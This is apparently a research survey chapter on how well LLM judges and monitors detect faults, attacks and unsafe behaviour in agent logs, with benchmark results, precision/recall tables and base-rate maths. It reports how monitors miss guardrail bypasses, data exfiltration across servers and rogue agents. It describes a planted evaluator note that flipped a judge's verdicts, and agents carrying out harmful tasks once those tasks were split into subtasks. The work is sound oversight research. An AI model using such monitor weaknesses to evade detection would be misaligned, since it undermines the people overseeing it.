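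The input restriction test used a simple classifier trained on word frequencies. It scored each step without seeing the task or any other step, then picked the highest-scoring one. It found the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs. GPT-4.1, which could read every step, found it in 59% of those runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57% and o3 in 56%. On 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents, the classifier found the faulty step 95% of the time using only the agent's written reasoning.

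Some of the injected errors were easy to recognise, such as one that began "Repetitive loop: repeating 'go to drawer 1' 3 times". But deleting such stock phrases lowered the classifier's score only to 98%. In another run, the agent announced that a book "has been accounted for", although the previous step stated that it had not found the book. A careful reader would check the claim against that previous step. The classifier couldn't, but it still picked the step with the error by relying on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Xu and Gao can't tell whether the injection left traces in the wording or the mistakes are just obvious. Either way, a classifier can get a perfect score without comparing steps.

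The ALFAgent logs contain a second cue to the responsible step. The developers injected an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and the log stopped recording the agent's reasoning when the run resumed. A rule that picks the last step with any recorded reasoning finds the correct step in 310 of the 311 runs.

To test whether judges were simply choosing the last step with reasoning, Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro write plausible reasoning for all the empty steps after the error. The error stayed where it was, but the reasoning now ran to step 30. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. Before the change, these judges had together correctly named the last step with reasoning 361 times, and none of those answers moved to step 30.

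The change lowered the scores of judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels much more. Xu and Gao trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, twice each. Before the change, all four judges scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1. After it, the two Qwen2.5-1.5B judges lost 98 and 99 points, and the two Qwen3-8B judges lost 36 and 31. The added text alone doesn't explain these drops, because Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points without the training. The trained judges had learned to look for the place where the reasoning stops.

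Few of the judges' answers moved all the way to step 30, and most fell between the error and the end of the run. Someone who checked only whether the answers followed the cue would have concluded that the judges did not rely on it, so the loss of accuracy is better evidence.

The other two tests matter most on AFTraj, a benchmark for multi-agent systems that mixes 108 injected errors with 55 natural failures. A judge sees one new turn at a time, and its first alarm counts as its answer. A word classifier that saw only the current turn and GPT-4.1, which saw all the turns so far, were each right on 82 of the 163 runs. Residual accuracy shows that they were right on different ones. In general,

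*judge's accuracy − program's accuracy = G − L*

where G is the share of runs that only the judge gets right and L the share that only the program gets right. Here each was 46 runs, so the difference was zero. GPT-4.1 found 57% of the errors that the classifier missed.

The aggregation test shows where the tie came from:

| Method | Injected errors | Natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
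| Word classifier, current turn only | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| Trained probe of Qwen3-8B's internal activity | 78% | 31% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% | 61% |

The classifier leads GPT-4.1 by 17.6 points on injected errors and trails it by 34.5 points on natural failures. The two would score equally on a test set with 66% injected errors (34.5 / (34.5 + 17.6)), which is almost exactly the share in AFTraj. The probe's narrow lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro would also disappear if that share fell below 63%. The second column is more relevant to developers who want to monitor real failures, and both trained methods do poorly there.

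Differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap. Every coding failure in the test set is injected, while most of the natural failures come from tool-use tasks. Among the 68 failures on tool-use tasks, the classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and the sample was too small to rule out chance. Firmer evidence comes from a set of 468 such failures, in which the words of a turn helped a classifier find injected errors but not natural ones.

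In Aegis, the audit's last example, a multi-agent conversation may contain several faulty agents. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent. On micro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50% and the rule 49%. When an answer had to name exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 21% and the rule 1.5%. Despite their similar micro-F1 scores, the two would not be equally useful to a developer who has to inspect every accused agent.

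Xu and Gao tested cue following only on ALFAgent. GPT-4.1 and o3 are old by late-2026 standards, so newer judges may compare steps much better. But the finding about the labels doesn't depend on how good the judges are, and it applies to anyone who trains a judge on those labels. *CatchBench* (2026) leaves out *Who&When Pro* because it could not treat several injections into the same original run as independent cases, which is a related problem.

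### Two errors and no decisive step

When one error is injected into a successful run, undoing it will also usually restore the success, so a decisive error exists, which is not guaranteed in natural failures.

Suppose a customer asks the refund desk to refund a broken lamp and cancel her order for a second one. The payment agent refunds the wrong amount at step 3, and the planner cancels the wrong order at step 6. The run succeeds only if both the refund and the cancellation are right.

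| Rerun | Refund | Cancellation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing corrected | Wrong | Wrong | Fails |
| Step 3 corrected | Right | Wrong | Fails |
| Step 6 corrected | Wrong | Right | Fails |
| Both corrected | Right | Right | Succeeds |

No single correction turns the failure into a success, so K(τ) is empty and has no earliest member. This run therefore has two obvious mistakes but no decisive error under the formal definition. Xia and colleagues define the decisive step only for runs where K(τ) is not empty, but their prompt still requires the judge to name a decisive step.

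The second row assumes that the planner repeats its mistake. But in the rerun that Xia and colleagues define, the agents choose their actions again after the correction, so the planner might cancel the right order this time. The label could therefore depend on chance as well as on the order of the mistakes. If the planner cancelled the right order in three of ten reruns, step 3 would count as decisive in those three. Step 6 could never count as decisive, because a rerun from there keeps the wrong refund.

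Every failed run has a point of no return, because by the last step nothing can change. In this example it is step 3, if the shop can't get its money back. The judge can therefore always name a step, but a developer who fixed only the refund would still have a desk that cancels the wrong orders.

Several errors per run may be common. Aegis has 24,843 injected errors in 9,533 runs, about 2.6 per run, though its developers chose how many to inject. The best evidence on natural failures comes from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three experts spent a total of about 346 hours independently marking every step that they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 multi-agent runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one.

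The researchers attribute this to different views of how the agents should have worked. One expert might expect them to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Some of the lone marks could also be oversights, because the experts did not discuss their disagreements. A more precise question probably removes part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues gave their three annotators a shared definition and asked for a single step. Before any discussion, agreement on the step was 0.64 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, although this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

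In and colleagues conclude that judges scored low on Who&When because it requires a single culprit, not because they lack ability. They asked each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them as responsible, and compared the ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. The models can clearly identify some of what went wrong. But a score of 0.44 is low enough to allow for many real mistakes, so the single-culprit requirement can't fully explain the low scores on Who&When.

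Answers can differ widely even on the narrower question of where the first mistake occurred. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares labels from several sources for the same runs. For one failed attempt to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, the labels include steps 12, 52 and 58, and three sources found no mistake.

### Asking for more than a name

To call an error decisive is to claim that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a judge can't establish this by reading a finished log, because it can't separate what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the system to the moment in question, change only the suspected cause and let the agents continue.

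Reruns need checking too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each with the same random seed. Even with no language model involved, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, all 24 runs matched. The final result was the same in every case, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. Whether such differences would affect real agents is unknown.

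For the refund desk, this suggests asking the judge for a list of suspected errors instead of one responsible agent. For each error, the judge could name the step where it began, the step where someone should have caught it and the correction that would have helped. The judge should also be allowed to answer that no single step explains the failure, or that the log doesn't contain enough evidence. A judge that may name only one agent cannot report collusion, which takes at least two. The developer also should not tell the judge how many responsible agents to look for. *POIROT* took that number from its answer key, but nobody knows it for a real failure.

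The developer could then test the list on a copy of the desk with a simulated bank. For the lamp and the cancelled order, the developer would correct each error separately, then both together, and rerun each version several times because the agents may act differently each time. If the desk succeeds only with both corrections, both errors need repair, whichever came first.

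## Precision and recall by type of fault and threat

A judge can be reliable on one kind of failure and nearly useless on another, depending largely on the evidence it needs. At the refund desk, a judge can identify a failed payment call from the returned error alone. It can recognize a 31-second call as unusual only if it knows that the others take about one second. To see that a full refund was too generous, it has to know the policy, and to find the currency error, it has to connect two lines from different agents.

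### Ten operational faults in 275 logs

The broadest test of operational faults is AgentChaosBench, which Zhang and colleagues built in August 2026 from five existing multi-agent applications. These write database queries, draft books, write social media posts, create web pages and help with recruitment. Each has three to five agents, all running on Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers ran five requests per application without a fault, then repeated every request with each of ten faults, which produced 25 clean logs and 250 faulty ones. They removed anything from the logs that would reveal that a fault had been injected.

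Each judge ranked the ten faults and "no fault" by likelihood. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the five judges, put the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty logs. The other four, Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, did so in 13.6% to 19.2%, and a random guess would be right 9% of the time. DeepSeek-v4-pro named both the right fault and the right component in 22% of cases. All five judges are weaker than the best models of late 2026, the Qwen models by a wide margin.

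The table shows how often the right fault was among a judge's top three, out of 25 logs per fault:

| Fault | What the researchers did | Evidence needed | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Made a tool return an error | Sign in one step | 24 | 25 |
| Handoff timeout | Made a handoff exceed its time limit | Sign in one step | 23 | 20 |
| Loop | Made an agent repeat the same call | Sign in one step | 2 | 6 |
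| Slow tool | Delayed a tool by 15 seconds | Normal run | 11 | 9 |
| Slow handoff | Delayed a handoff by 15 seconds | Normal run | 7 | 13 |
| Wrong tool | Redirected a call to another tool | Normal run | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong agent | Redirected a handoff to another agent | Normal run | 10 | 3 |
| Context overflow | Added an oversized response | Normal run | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted output | Altered what a tool returned | Normal run | 4 | 5 |
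| Bypassed guardrail | Let through a request that the guardrail should block | Policy | 1 | 1 |

Three labels drawn at random would include the right one in about 7 of 25 logs. DeepSeek-v4-pro clearly beats that rate only on tool failures and timeouts, which make up 47 of its 85 hits. Its counts for individual faults are also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test, it changed its first choice in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

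A judge with a low count may have detected faults but given them the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or the precision for each fault. Of the 25 clean logs, DeepSeek-v4-pro recognised 22 as clean and Qwen3-14B recognised 24, but the smallest Qwen model recognised only one. That model also had the highest count for context overflow, 8 of 25, because it reported this fault in many kinds of logs.

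### Signs in a single step

A failed tool call leaves an error status in the log, and even the smallest Qwen model listed this fault in 24 of 25 cases. A simple rule could probably do as well, though Zhang and colleagues have not tested one.

Judges can miss a fault even when a visible sign of it is in the log. In the loop logs, an agent made the same call at least three times, and the judges' compact view of the log included a count of identical calls. DeepSeek-v4-pro still listed the loop in only 2 of 25 cases.

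Judges did much better on loops in November 2026, when Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested them on 292 logs from single web agents. Experts had labelled each run for success, unnecessary repetition and unintended side effects. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, with and without reasoning, scored between 84% and 90% on loops. The measure was F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

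*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

Subramanian doesn't report the precision and recall behind these scores, or how many runs had loops. If most runs had loops, a judge could get a high F1 by flagging every run. But Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities instead of text, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on loops. AUROC doesn't depend on how common loops are, so the larger judges probably recognise them too.

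Subramanian asked directly whether the agent had repeated itself, while Zhang and colleagues asked for a ranking of eleven labels. A web agent stuck on a page may also repeat itself for much of a run, which is easier to notice than three identical calls among a hundred spans. And repetition can be normal, as in one of the book-writing logs, where the software that runs the agents made 1,591 identical checks of a message queue.

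Many attacks are also visible in a single message. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a monitor that reads everything agents post to a shared channel. It alerts a coordinator, which can quarantine the sender. In November 2026 they tested a prototype on 1,000 messages written by Grok 4.7, half of them attacks. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, flagged 83.8% of the attacks and 11.4% of the harmless messages. Its recall varied between the five families of attack:

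| Attack | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration (sending out private data) | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Tool abuse | 47 of 50 | 94% |
| Identity attack | 44 of 50 | 88% |
| Prompt injection | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Hallucination | 68 of 100 | 68% |

Hallucination here covers false or unsupported statements and prompts meant to produce them. Gemma could not look anything up, so it had to judge these from its own knowledge, which may explain the low recall. Across all families, it caught every easy attack, 79% of the medium ones and 69% of the hard ones.

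Its overall precision was 88% on a test set where half the messages were attacks. Gosmar and Dahl do not break down the 57 false alarms by attack family, so the precision for each family is unknown.

Gemma was much worse at classifying attacks than at detecting them. It assigned only 8 of the 50 identity attacks to the right family and labelled most of the others as prompt injection. A coordinator that relied on these labels to decide when to revoke stolen credentials would therefore often take the wrong action.

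These results probably overstate how well Gemma would do in a real system. A language model wrote the messages, which may make them easier for another model to classify than attacks written by people. Nearly all the conversations also had only one message, so the test provides little evidence of how well Gemma would classify attacks that build up gradually.

### Differences from a normal run

Some faulty logs look ordinary until someone compares them with a normal run. For example, a redirected call may return valid data from the wrong tool, and a judge that doesn't know which tool the agent meant to use has no obvious reason to flag the call.

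Even a delay can be hard to detect when it affects a handoff between agents, because the handoff's recorded duration includes the time the receiving agent spends working, which varies from run to run. When Zhang and colleagues delayed a tool by 15 seconds, its recorded duration typically rose by 15 seconds. With the same delay, handoffs took anywhere from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more than in the clean run.

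Three Qwen judges identified faults more accurately when they were also given the fault-free run of the same request. The share of logs with the right fault among the judge's top three rose by 4 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 5 for the 4-billion and 11 for the 14-billion. For the largest model, the gain was 55 points on context overflow and 35 points on slow tools. Both faults change something the judge can measure, such as the size of a response or how long a call takes.

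Recall on corrupted output fell by 5 to 15 points when judges compared two logs. Two normal runs may differ in wording, so a judge still has to decide whether a difference matters. Zhang and colleagues did not report this test for DeepSeek-v4-pro, and stronger judges may make better use of the comparison. Judges also need a high enough output limit to complete it. A fourth Qwen model used up its limit reasoning about the two logs and failed to return a valid ranking in more than half the cases.

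When a request has just gone wrong, a shop has no fault-free run of the same request for comparison, but the judge could learn from old logs how long a refund call usually takes, how large its response is and which agent normally handles it. The 31-second refund for the kettle would then have stood out, although nobody has shown that such averages work as well as a matching run.

### Policy and the user's intent

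Giving judges a normal run for comparison didn't help them detect bypassed guardrails. In these logs, the guardrail ran, returned "pass" and raised no error. No judge listed the fault in more than 1 of 25 cases, and judges usually answered that nothing was wrong. To catch a bypass, a judge has to check independently whether the policy allows the request, so it needs the policy and a reason to doubt the guardrail's result.

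Part of the near-zero recall may also come from a problem with the test. Zhang and colleagues define a bypass as a "pass" on a request that breaks the policy, but they explain the lack of improvement by saying that the guardrail also passes a benign request in the normal run. If some of the requests were benign, a judge that reported no fault was not entirely wrong.

An unrequested side effect, such as a web agent changing an account setting, is a fault only if the user didn't want it. On Subramanian's web logs, the four judges that did well on loops had F1 scores of only 27% to 34% on side effects. An F1 of 30% could mean that precision and recall are both 30%, or that the judge catches 90% of side effects with a precision of 18%. The scores are rough because only 19 of the 292 runs had side effects.

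The judges in that test read the agent's steps and the text of the final page, without screenshots, so they may not have seen some of the changes. But adding screenshots may not solve the problem. In the computer-use study by Lù and colleagues, GPT-5.5 could open any screenshot and still identified few unrequested side effects.

Judges do far better when someone tells them exactly what would count as harm. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, gave computer-use agents 300 harmless-sounding requests that could lead to harm, such as following the steps in an email that turns out to be a phishing attempt. For each task, experts wrote down which actions would make the run unsafe. On 250 of the tasks, GPT-4o received the user's request, the full log and this rule, and gave a verdict. (The other 50 involved pop-ups, where the position of the agent's click settles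 the matter.)

The study compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels for CoAct-1, a multi-agent system. The version it checked used GPT-5 to divide up the work and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to operate the computer.

| Kind of harm | Tasks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial sites, malware, system sabotage, code injection, deceptive agreements | 92 | 100% | 100% |
| Phishing | 64 | 98% | 98% |
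| Data exfiltration | 25 | 100% | 96% |
| Illegal content | 25 | 100% | 95% |
| Misinformation | 13 | 90% | 100% |
| Harassment | 12 | 100% | 91% |
| Fraud and forgery | 19 | 83% | 91% |

GPT-4o is far behind the frontier models of late 2026, so much of the credit for these high scores belongs to the rules. The high share of unsafe runs also helped. Judging from the agreement figures, 58 of the 64 phishing runs and 11 of the 12 harassment runs were unsafe, so the judge had few chances to raise a false alarm. In the fraud category, it wrongly flagged two of about eight safe runs.

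Nobody can write a new rule for every request that reaches a live system. But the refund desk handles the same few kinds of request repeatedly, so its policy could serve much the same purpose as rules written for each request.

A monitor also needs the user's original request, because the instructions that agents pass to one another may not reveal what the user wanted. Ding and colleagues studied 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but carried out as part of CoAct-1. The model caused harm in 28% of the tasks when they gave it the original requests again, and in 79% when they gave it the complete list of subtasks instead. Asking the model to reconstruct the user's request from the subtasks didn't help, as the reconstructed requests led to harm in 86% of tasks. This experiment tested an agent, not a judge, but a judge that reads only the subtasks would lack the same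 information.

### One rubric for four collections of logs

Without a rule for each task, judges have to rely on a general rubric. In September 2026, Wang and Gao tested five judges with such a rubric on 5,219 logs of tool-using agents (*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*). The logs come from four existing collections, and none involves a team of agents. Judges assess whether the agent stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it did anything unsafe, even at the user's request. They rate each log from 1 (clearly safe) to 5 (severe harm), and a rating of 3 or more counts as a flag.

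Four of the judges were ordinary language models that explained their verdicts. JEV, from the company TypeSafe AI, is a decision model, which answers fixed questions with scores and probabilities and writes no explanation. The table compares it with GLM-5.2, the language model with the best overall results:

| Collection | What it tests | Unsafe logs | GLM-5.2: precision, recall | JEV: precision, recall |
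|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Risks that depend on context | 298 of 564 | 99%, 88% | 93%, 85% |
| ATBench500 | Unsafe agent behaviour | 250 of 500 | 97%, 77% | 89%, 99% |
| TraceSafe | Tool use in altered logs | 270 of 540 | 92%, 60% | 72%, 64% |
| MCPHunt | Data moving between servers | 797 of 3,615 | 80%, 31% | 55%, 69% |

When GLM-5.2 flagged a log, it was usually right, but the share of unsafe logs it caught fell from 88% to 31%. JEV had a higher average F1, 78% against 74%. This average isn't much use for choosing between them, because JEV scored higher on ATBench500 and MCPHunt, and GLM-5.2 scored higher on the other two.

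The other judges had more obvious weaknesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about three quarters of the safe logs in R-Judge and ATBench500. Qwen3-Next-80B rarely raised a false alarm, but its recall fell from 79% on R-Judge to 14% on MCPHunt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a valid verdict for only 59% of the logs. All these models are less capable than the best models of late 2026.

The precision and recall in the table leave out logs without a valid verdict, which makes some judges look better than they are. GLM-5.2 returned no valid verdict on 292 logs, and 206 of these (71%) were unsafe, compared with 31% of all logs. Wang and Gao don't explain the difference. If each missing verdict on an unsafe log counts as a miss, GLM-5.2's recall falls from 77% to 56% on ATBench500 and from 60% to 48% on TraceSafe. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's official recall on ATBench500 is 88%, but it returned a verdict on only 16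 of the 250 unsafe logs and flagged 14 of them.

A developer could treat a missing verdict as an alarm. On ATBench500, this would raise GLM-5.2's recall to 84%, with a false-alarm rate of 7%.

The results also depend on the labels. Wang and Gao kept the original labels for R-Judge and ATBench500 but revised those for TraceSafe and MCPHunt to reflect what the agent did. For example, a log now counts as safe if the agent reads an injected instruction and resists it. This is sensible for a monitor, which should not report an agent for being attacked. But some apparent mistakes by the judges may be mistakes in the labels, and Wang and Gao recommend independent review of labels in future work. Scores based on the revised labels are not comparable with results that use the original ones.

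JEV's main attractions are its speed and low cost. It typically judged a log in one second for about 0.02 cents, while GLM-5.2 took 33 seconds and cost 1.5 cents. But JEV's vulnerability to manipulation is a concern. Subramanian had judges choose between two answers and inserted a note to the evaluator in the worse one. The note reversed 23% of JEV 1.14's correct choices, compared with 0.4% to 2.3% for the Claude and GPT judges. The test used chat answers rather than agent logs, but an attacker could put a similar note in a message to the refund desk.

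### Links between distant steps

All four language models had their lowest recall on MCPHunt. The name refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to servers that provide tools and data. MCPHunt's developers planted identifiable data, such as fake credentials, and recorded where it ended up. A judge has to connect the step where the agent read the data with a later step where it sent the data elsewhere, then decide whether the user had allowed this. Half the logs have 12 steps or more, and the longest has 112.

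GLM-5.2 flagged 225 of the 721 unsafe MCPHunt logs on which it gave a verdict. It also flagged 2.1% of the safe logs, the same rate as on ATBench500. Its precision was lower than on ATBench500 mainly because unsafe logs were rarer and it missed more of them.

The evidence that longer logs are harder to judge is mixed. Across the other three collections combined, GLM-5.2's F1 was 83% on logs with up to four steps, 90% on those with five to eight, 71% on those with nine to sixteen, and 73% on the few longer ones. The need to follow data across servers may matter more than the number of steps, but no test has separated the two.

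The instructions may also have lowered GLM-5.2's recall. The language models were instructed to look for evidence against a violation and warned that ordinary use of data by the intended tool is not a leak. JEV's shorter instructions included neither point. JEV caught 69% of the unsafe logs but also flagged 17% of the safe ones, eight times GLM-5.2's rate. It may give a rating of 3 more readily without being any better at following the data.

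Gosmar and Dahl also tried to detect attacks that develop over several messages, using two kinds of simple check and no language model. Fixed text patterns caught 23 of 50 hostile conversations without a false alarm. A check for bursts of messages, repeated probing and unusual message lengths caught 40, but it also flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone had good reason to repeat a question. Together, the checks caught all 50 hostile conversations, with the same 25 false alarms. A language model might be able to tell an impatient customer from an attacker, but this test did not measure that.

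### Threats without a measured recall

Judges already monitor many threats for which nobody has established how much they miss. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TrinityGuard*, present a framework that tests and monitors multi-agent systems for 20 risks in three tiers. The first covers risks within one agent, the second covers communication between agents, and the third covers the system as a whole. The table shows which of these risks at least roughly match an attack for which Gosmar and Dahl or Ding and colleagues measured a judge's recall:

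| Tier | Recall measured | No recall measured |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, unauthorised code, hallucination, tool misuse | Jailbreaks, excessive agency, memory poisoning |
| Communication | Identity spoofing, in single messages | Malicious instructions that spread, amplified misinformation, unchecked output, goal drift between agents, message tampering |
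| Whole system | None | Cascading failure, sandbox escape, insufficient monitoring, group hallucination, harmful emergent behaviour, rogue agents |

TrinityGuard reports a pass rate for each risk, which is the share of tests in which an LLM judge found no violation. Across 300 automatically generated systems, the average pass rate was 6.8% for risks within a single agent, 13.2% for risks in communication between agents and 1.3% for system-wide risks. These low rates could mean that the systems are very unsafe, that the judge flags too many tests, or both.

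People would have to label a sample of the same runs to separate these possibilities. Wang and colleagues leave judge accuracy by type of risk to future work. Their results therefore don't show that a judge in a live system would recognise a group hallucination, in which several agents confirm one another's inventions.

The nearest evidence on rogue agents comes from *POIROT*, where the trading team rarely identified a disguised saboteur after a full discussion, even though every run contained a fault. Detection of collusion is also unmeasured. Gosmar and Dahl proposed defending against it with a monitor that sees all messages, but did not test the monitor against colluding agents.

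### Results by type

The table groups the results by the evidence a judge needs. For AgentChaosBench, recall is the share of cases where the right fault was among the judge's top three. The rows differ in their logs, judges and base rates, so small gaps between them mean little and an average across them would be meaningless.

| Fault or threat | Evidence needed | Precision | Recall | Source, judge and logs |
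|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure; handoff timeout | Sign in one step | Not reported | 96%; 92% | Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-pro, several agents |
| Injected loop | Sign in one step | Not reported | 8% | Same |
| Loop by a web agent | Sign in nearby steps | Only F1: 84–90% | Only F1 | Subramanian, Claude and GPT judges, one agent |
| Data exfiltration; tool abuse; identity attack; prompt injection | Sign in one message | 88% for all five families | 100%; 94%; 88%; 80% | Gosmar and Dahl, Gemma 4 12B, synthetic messages between agents |
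| Hallucination | Outside knowledge | Included in the 88% | 68% | Same |
| Slow tool; slow handoff | Normal run | Not reported | 44%; 28% | Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-pro, several agents |
| Wrong tool; wrong agent | Normal run | Not reported | 12%; 40% | Same |
| Context overflow; corrupted output | Normal run | Not reported | 0%; 16% | Same |
| Bypassed guardrail | Policy | Not reported | 4% | Same |
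| Unrequested side effect | User's intent | Only F1: 27–34% | Only F1 | Subramanian, Claude and GPT judges, one agent |
| Eleven kinds of computer-use harm | Policy, supplied as a rule for each task | 83–100% | 91–100% | Ding and colleagues, GPT-4o, several agents |
| Risks that depend on context (R-Judge) | Policy and intent | 99% | 88% | Wang and Gao, GLM-5.2, tool-using agents |
| Unsafe behaviour (ATBench500) | Policy and intent | 97% | 77% | Same |
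| Unsafe tool use (TraceSafe) | Policy and intent | 92% | 60% | Same |
| Data moving between servers (MCPHunt) | Link between distant steps, and intent | 80% | 31% | Same |
| Cascading failure, group hallucination, rogue agents | Link between several agents | Not measured | Not measured | Wang and colleagues, LLM judge, several agents |

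## Alarm thresholds, rare failures and false alarms

Many judges return a score instead of a yes or no. At the refund desk, a judge might rate each run from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to have gone wrong, and software would alert a clerk whenever the rating passed a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would also trigger alerts for runs that scored between 0.4 and 0.7. Some of these would be failures, which would raise recall, and the rest would be sound runs, which would raise the false-alarm rate. Precision usually falls, because a useful judge gives most sound runs low scores, so a lower threshold flags more of them for each extra failure it catches.

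A study from August 2026 shows the size of the trade-off. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs of single agents operating Android phones, 439 of which had failed according to human annotators. In one test, six judging methods running on GPT-5-mini each voted on whether a run had succeeded. The study treats a successful run as the positive case, so its published recall is the share of good runs that the judge accepts. Converted to failures, the results are roughly these:

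| Alarm rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 6 methods vote "failure" | 88% | 7% | 92% |
| At least 2 of 6 methods vote "failure" | 96% | 33% | 72% |

A threshold is useful only if the scores vary. Judges prompted to rate their confidence as high, medium or low gave "high" for at least 95% of verdicts and never gave "low". Counting votes produced a much more usable score.

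### Precision when failures are rare

Suppose a system produces *N* runs with base rate *b*, and the judge has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*. There are *Nb* failures, of which the judge flags *Nbr*. There are *N*(1 − *b*) sound runs, of which it flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f*. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

*precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)*

In Gosmar and Dahl's test, Gemma 4 12B caught 83.8% of attacks and flagged 11.4% of harmless messages. Half the messages were attacks, so its precision was 88% (0.419 / (0.419 + 0.057)).

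If a live system had 100 attacks among 10,000 messages, Gemma would catch about 84 of them at the same recall and false-alarm rate. It would also raise about 1,129 false alarms, 11.4% of the other 9,900 messages. Only 84 of some 1,213 alarms would be real, a precision of about 7%.

Gosmar and Dahl also tested Qwen3, which caught only 43.4% of attacks but flagged just 2.2% of harmless messages. The table shows what the formula predicts for both models:

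| Share of messages that are attacks | Gemma 4 12B: precision | Qwen3: precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 95% |
| 10% | 45% | 69% |
| 1% | 7% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 2% |

The formula is easier to interpret when written as odds:

*precision / (1 − precision) = b / (1 − b) × r / f*

An alarm from Gemma multiplies the odds of an attack by about 7, its recall divided by its false-alarm rate (0.838 / 0.114). At a 1% base rate, where the odds start at 1 to 99, this gives a precision of 7%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 8%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.85% would raise it to 50%.

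Developers need many clean runs to confirm that a judge's false-alarm rate is low. Mohammadi's 100 clean runs, for example, could not rule out a rate of 3.6% for his step judge. At that rate, if 1% of runs failed and the judge caught every failure, as few as 22% of its alarms might be correct.

The formula also needs a base rate, which a careless count can greatly overstate. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored the same 258 attacks on tool-using agents in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. It was only 1.2% when scoring was based on what the agent did with the tool, because agents often needed the same tool for their legitimate work. A judge with Gemma's error rates would have a precision of 67% at a base rate of 21.7%, but 8% at a base rate of 1.2%.

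### What a default threshold measures

Shaw also tested a judge that reviews tool calls before they run. In this September 2026 study, a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra worked with emails, files and a database in 95 scenarios. In 43 of them, an attacker had hidden instructions in something the agent would read. The judge, whose model Shaw does not name, compared each proposed call with the user's request and returned a verdict and a confidence level.

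In 367 decisions, the judge blocked 6% of legitimate calls and missed the only harmful one. The agent failed to complete 6 of 52 ordinary tasks with the judge in place, compared with 4 without it.

The judge's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.63. Because the data contained only one harmful call, this means the judge rated that call more suspicious than about 63% of the legitimate ones. A threshold low enough to catch it would have blocked more than a third of legitimate calls. But a second attack could have ranked anywhere, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well this judge detects attacks, as Shaw acknowledges. The 6% figure is based on far more data.

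Shaw concludes that comparing judges at their default thresholds "measures threshold placement, not discrimination". Two judges can rank every call in the same order, yet one will look strict and the other lax if their thresholds differ. Shaw recommends deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, then setting the threshold to match. This argument doesn't depend on the single attack, and the phone study supports it better.

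Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs. In 30 of them, the judges rejected a successful run, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and in 71 of them the judges accepted a failed run. They often overlooked a condition, such as a request for the nearest car park, or counted a half-finished task as complete. Both models are well behind the frontier of late 2026.

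It would be easy to conclude that GPT-5-mini is strict and Qwen lenient, but the balance also depends on the method. This table, converted from the study's results, shows the share of failures caught and then the share of good runs rejected:

| What the method shows the judge | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| All screenshots, with the agent's taps marked | 85%, 5% | 60%, 2% |
| Up to 48 screenshots, with a simple prompt | 86%, 5% | 78%, 8% |
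| Last screenshot, on-screen elements and a summary of the steps | 91%, 25% | 73%, 5% |
| Last screenshot and on-screen elements | 93%, 38% | 80%, 17% |

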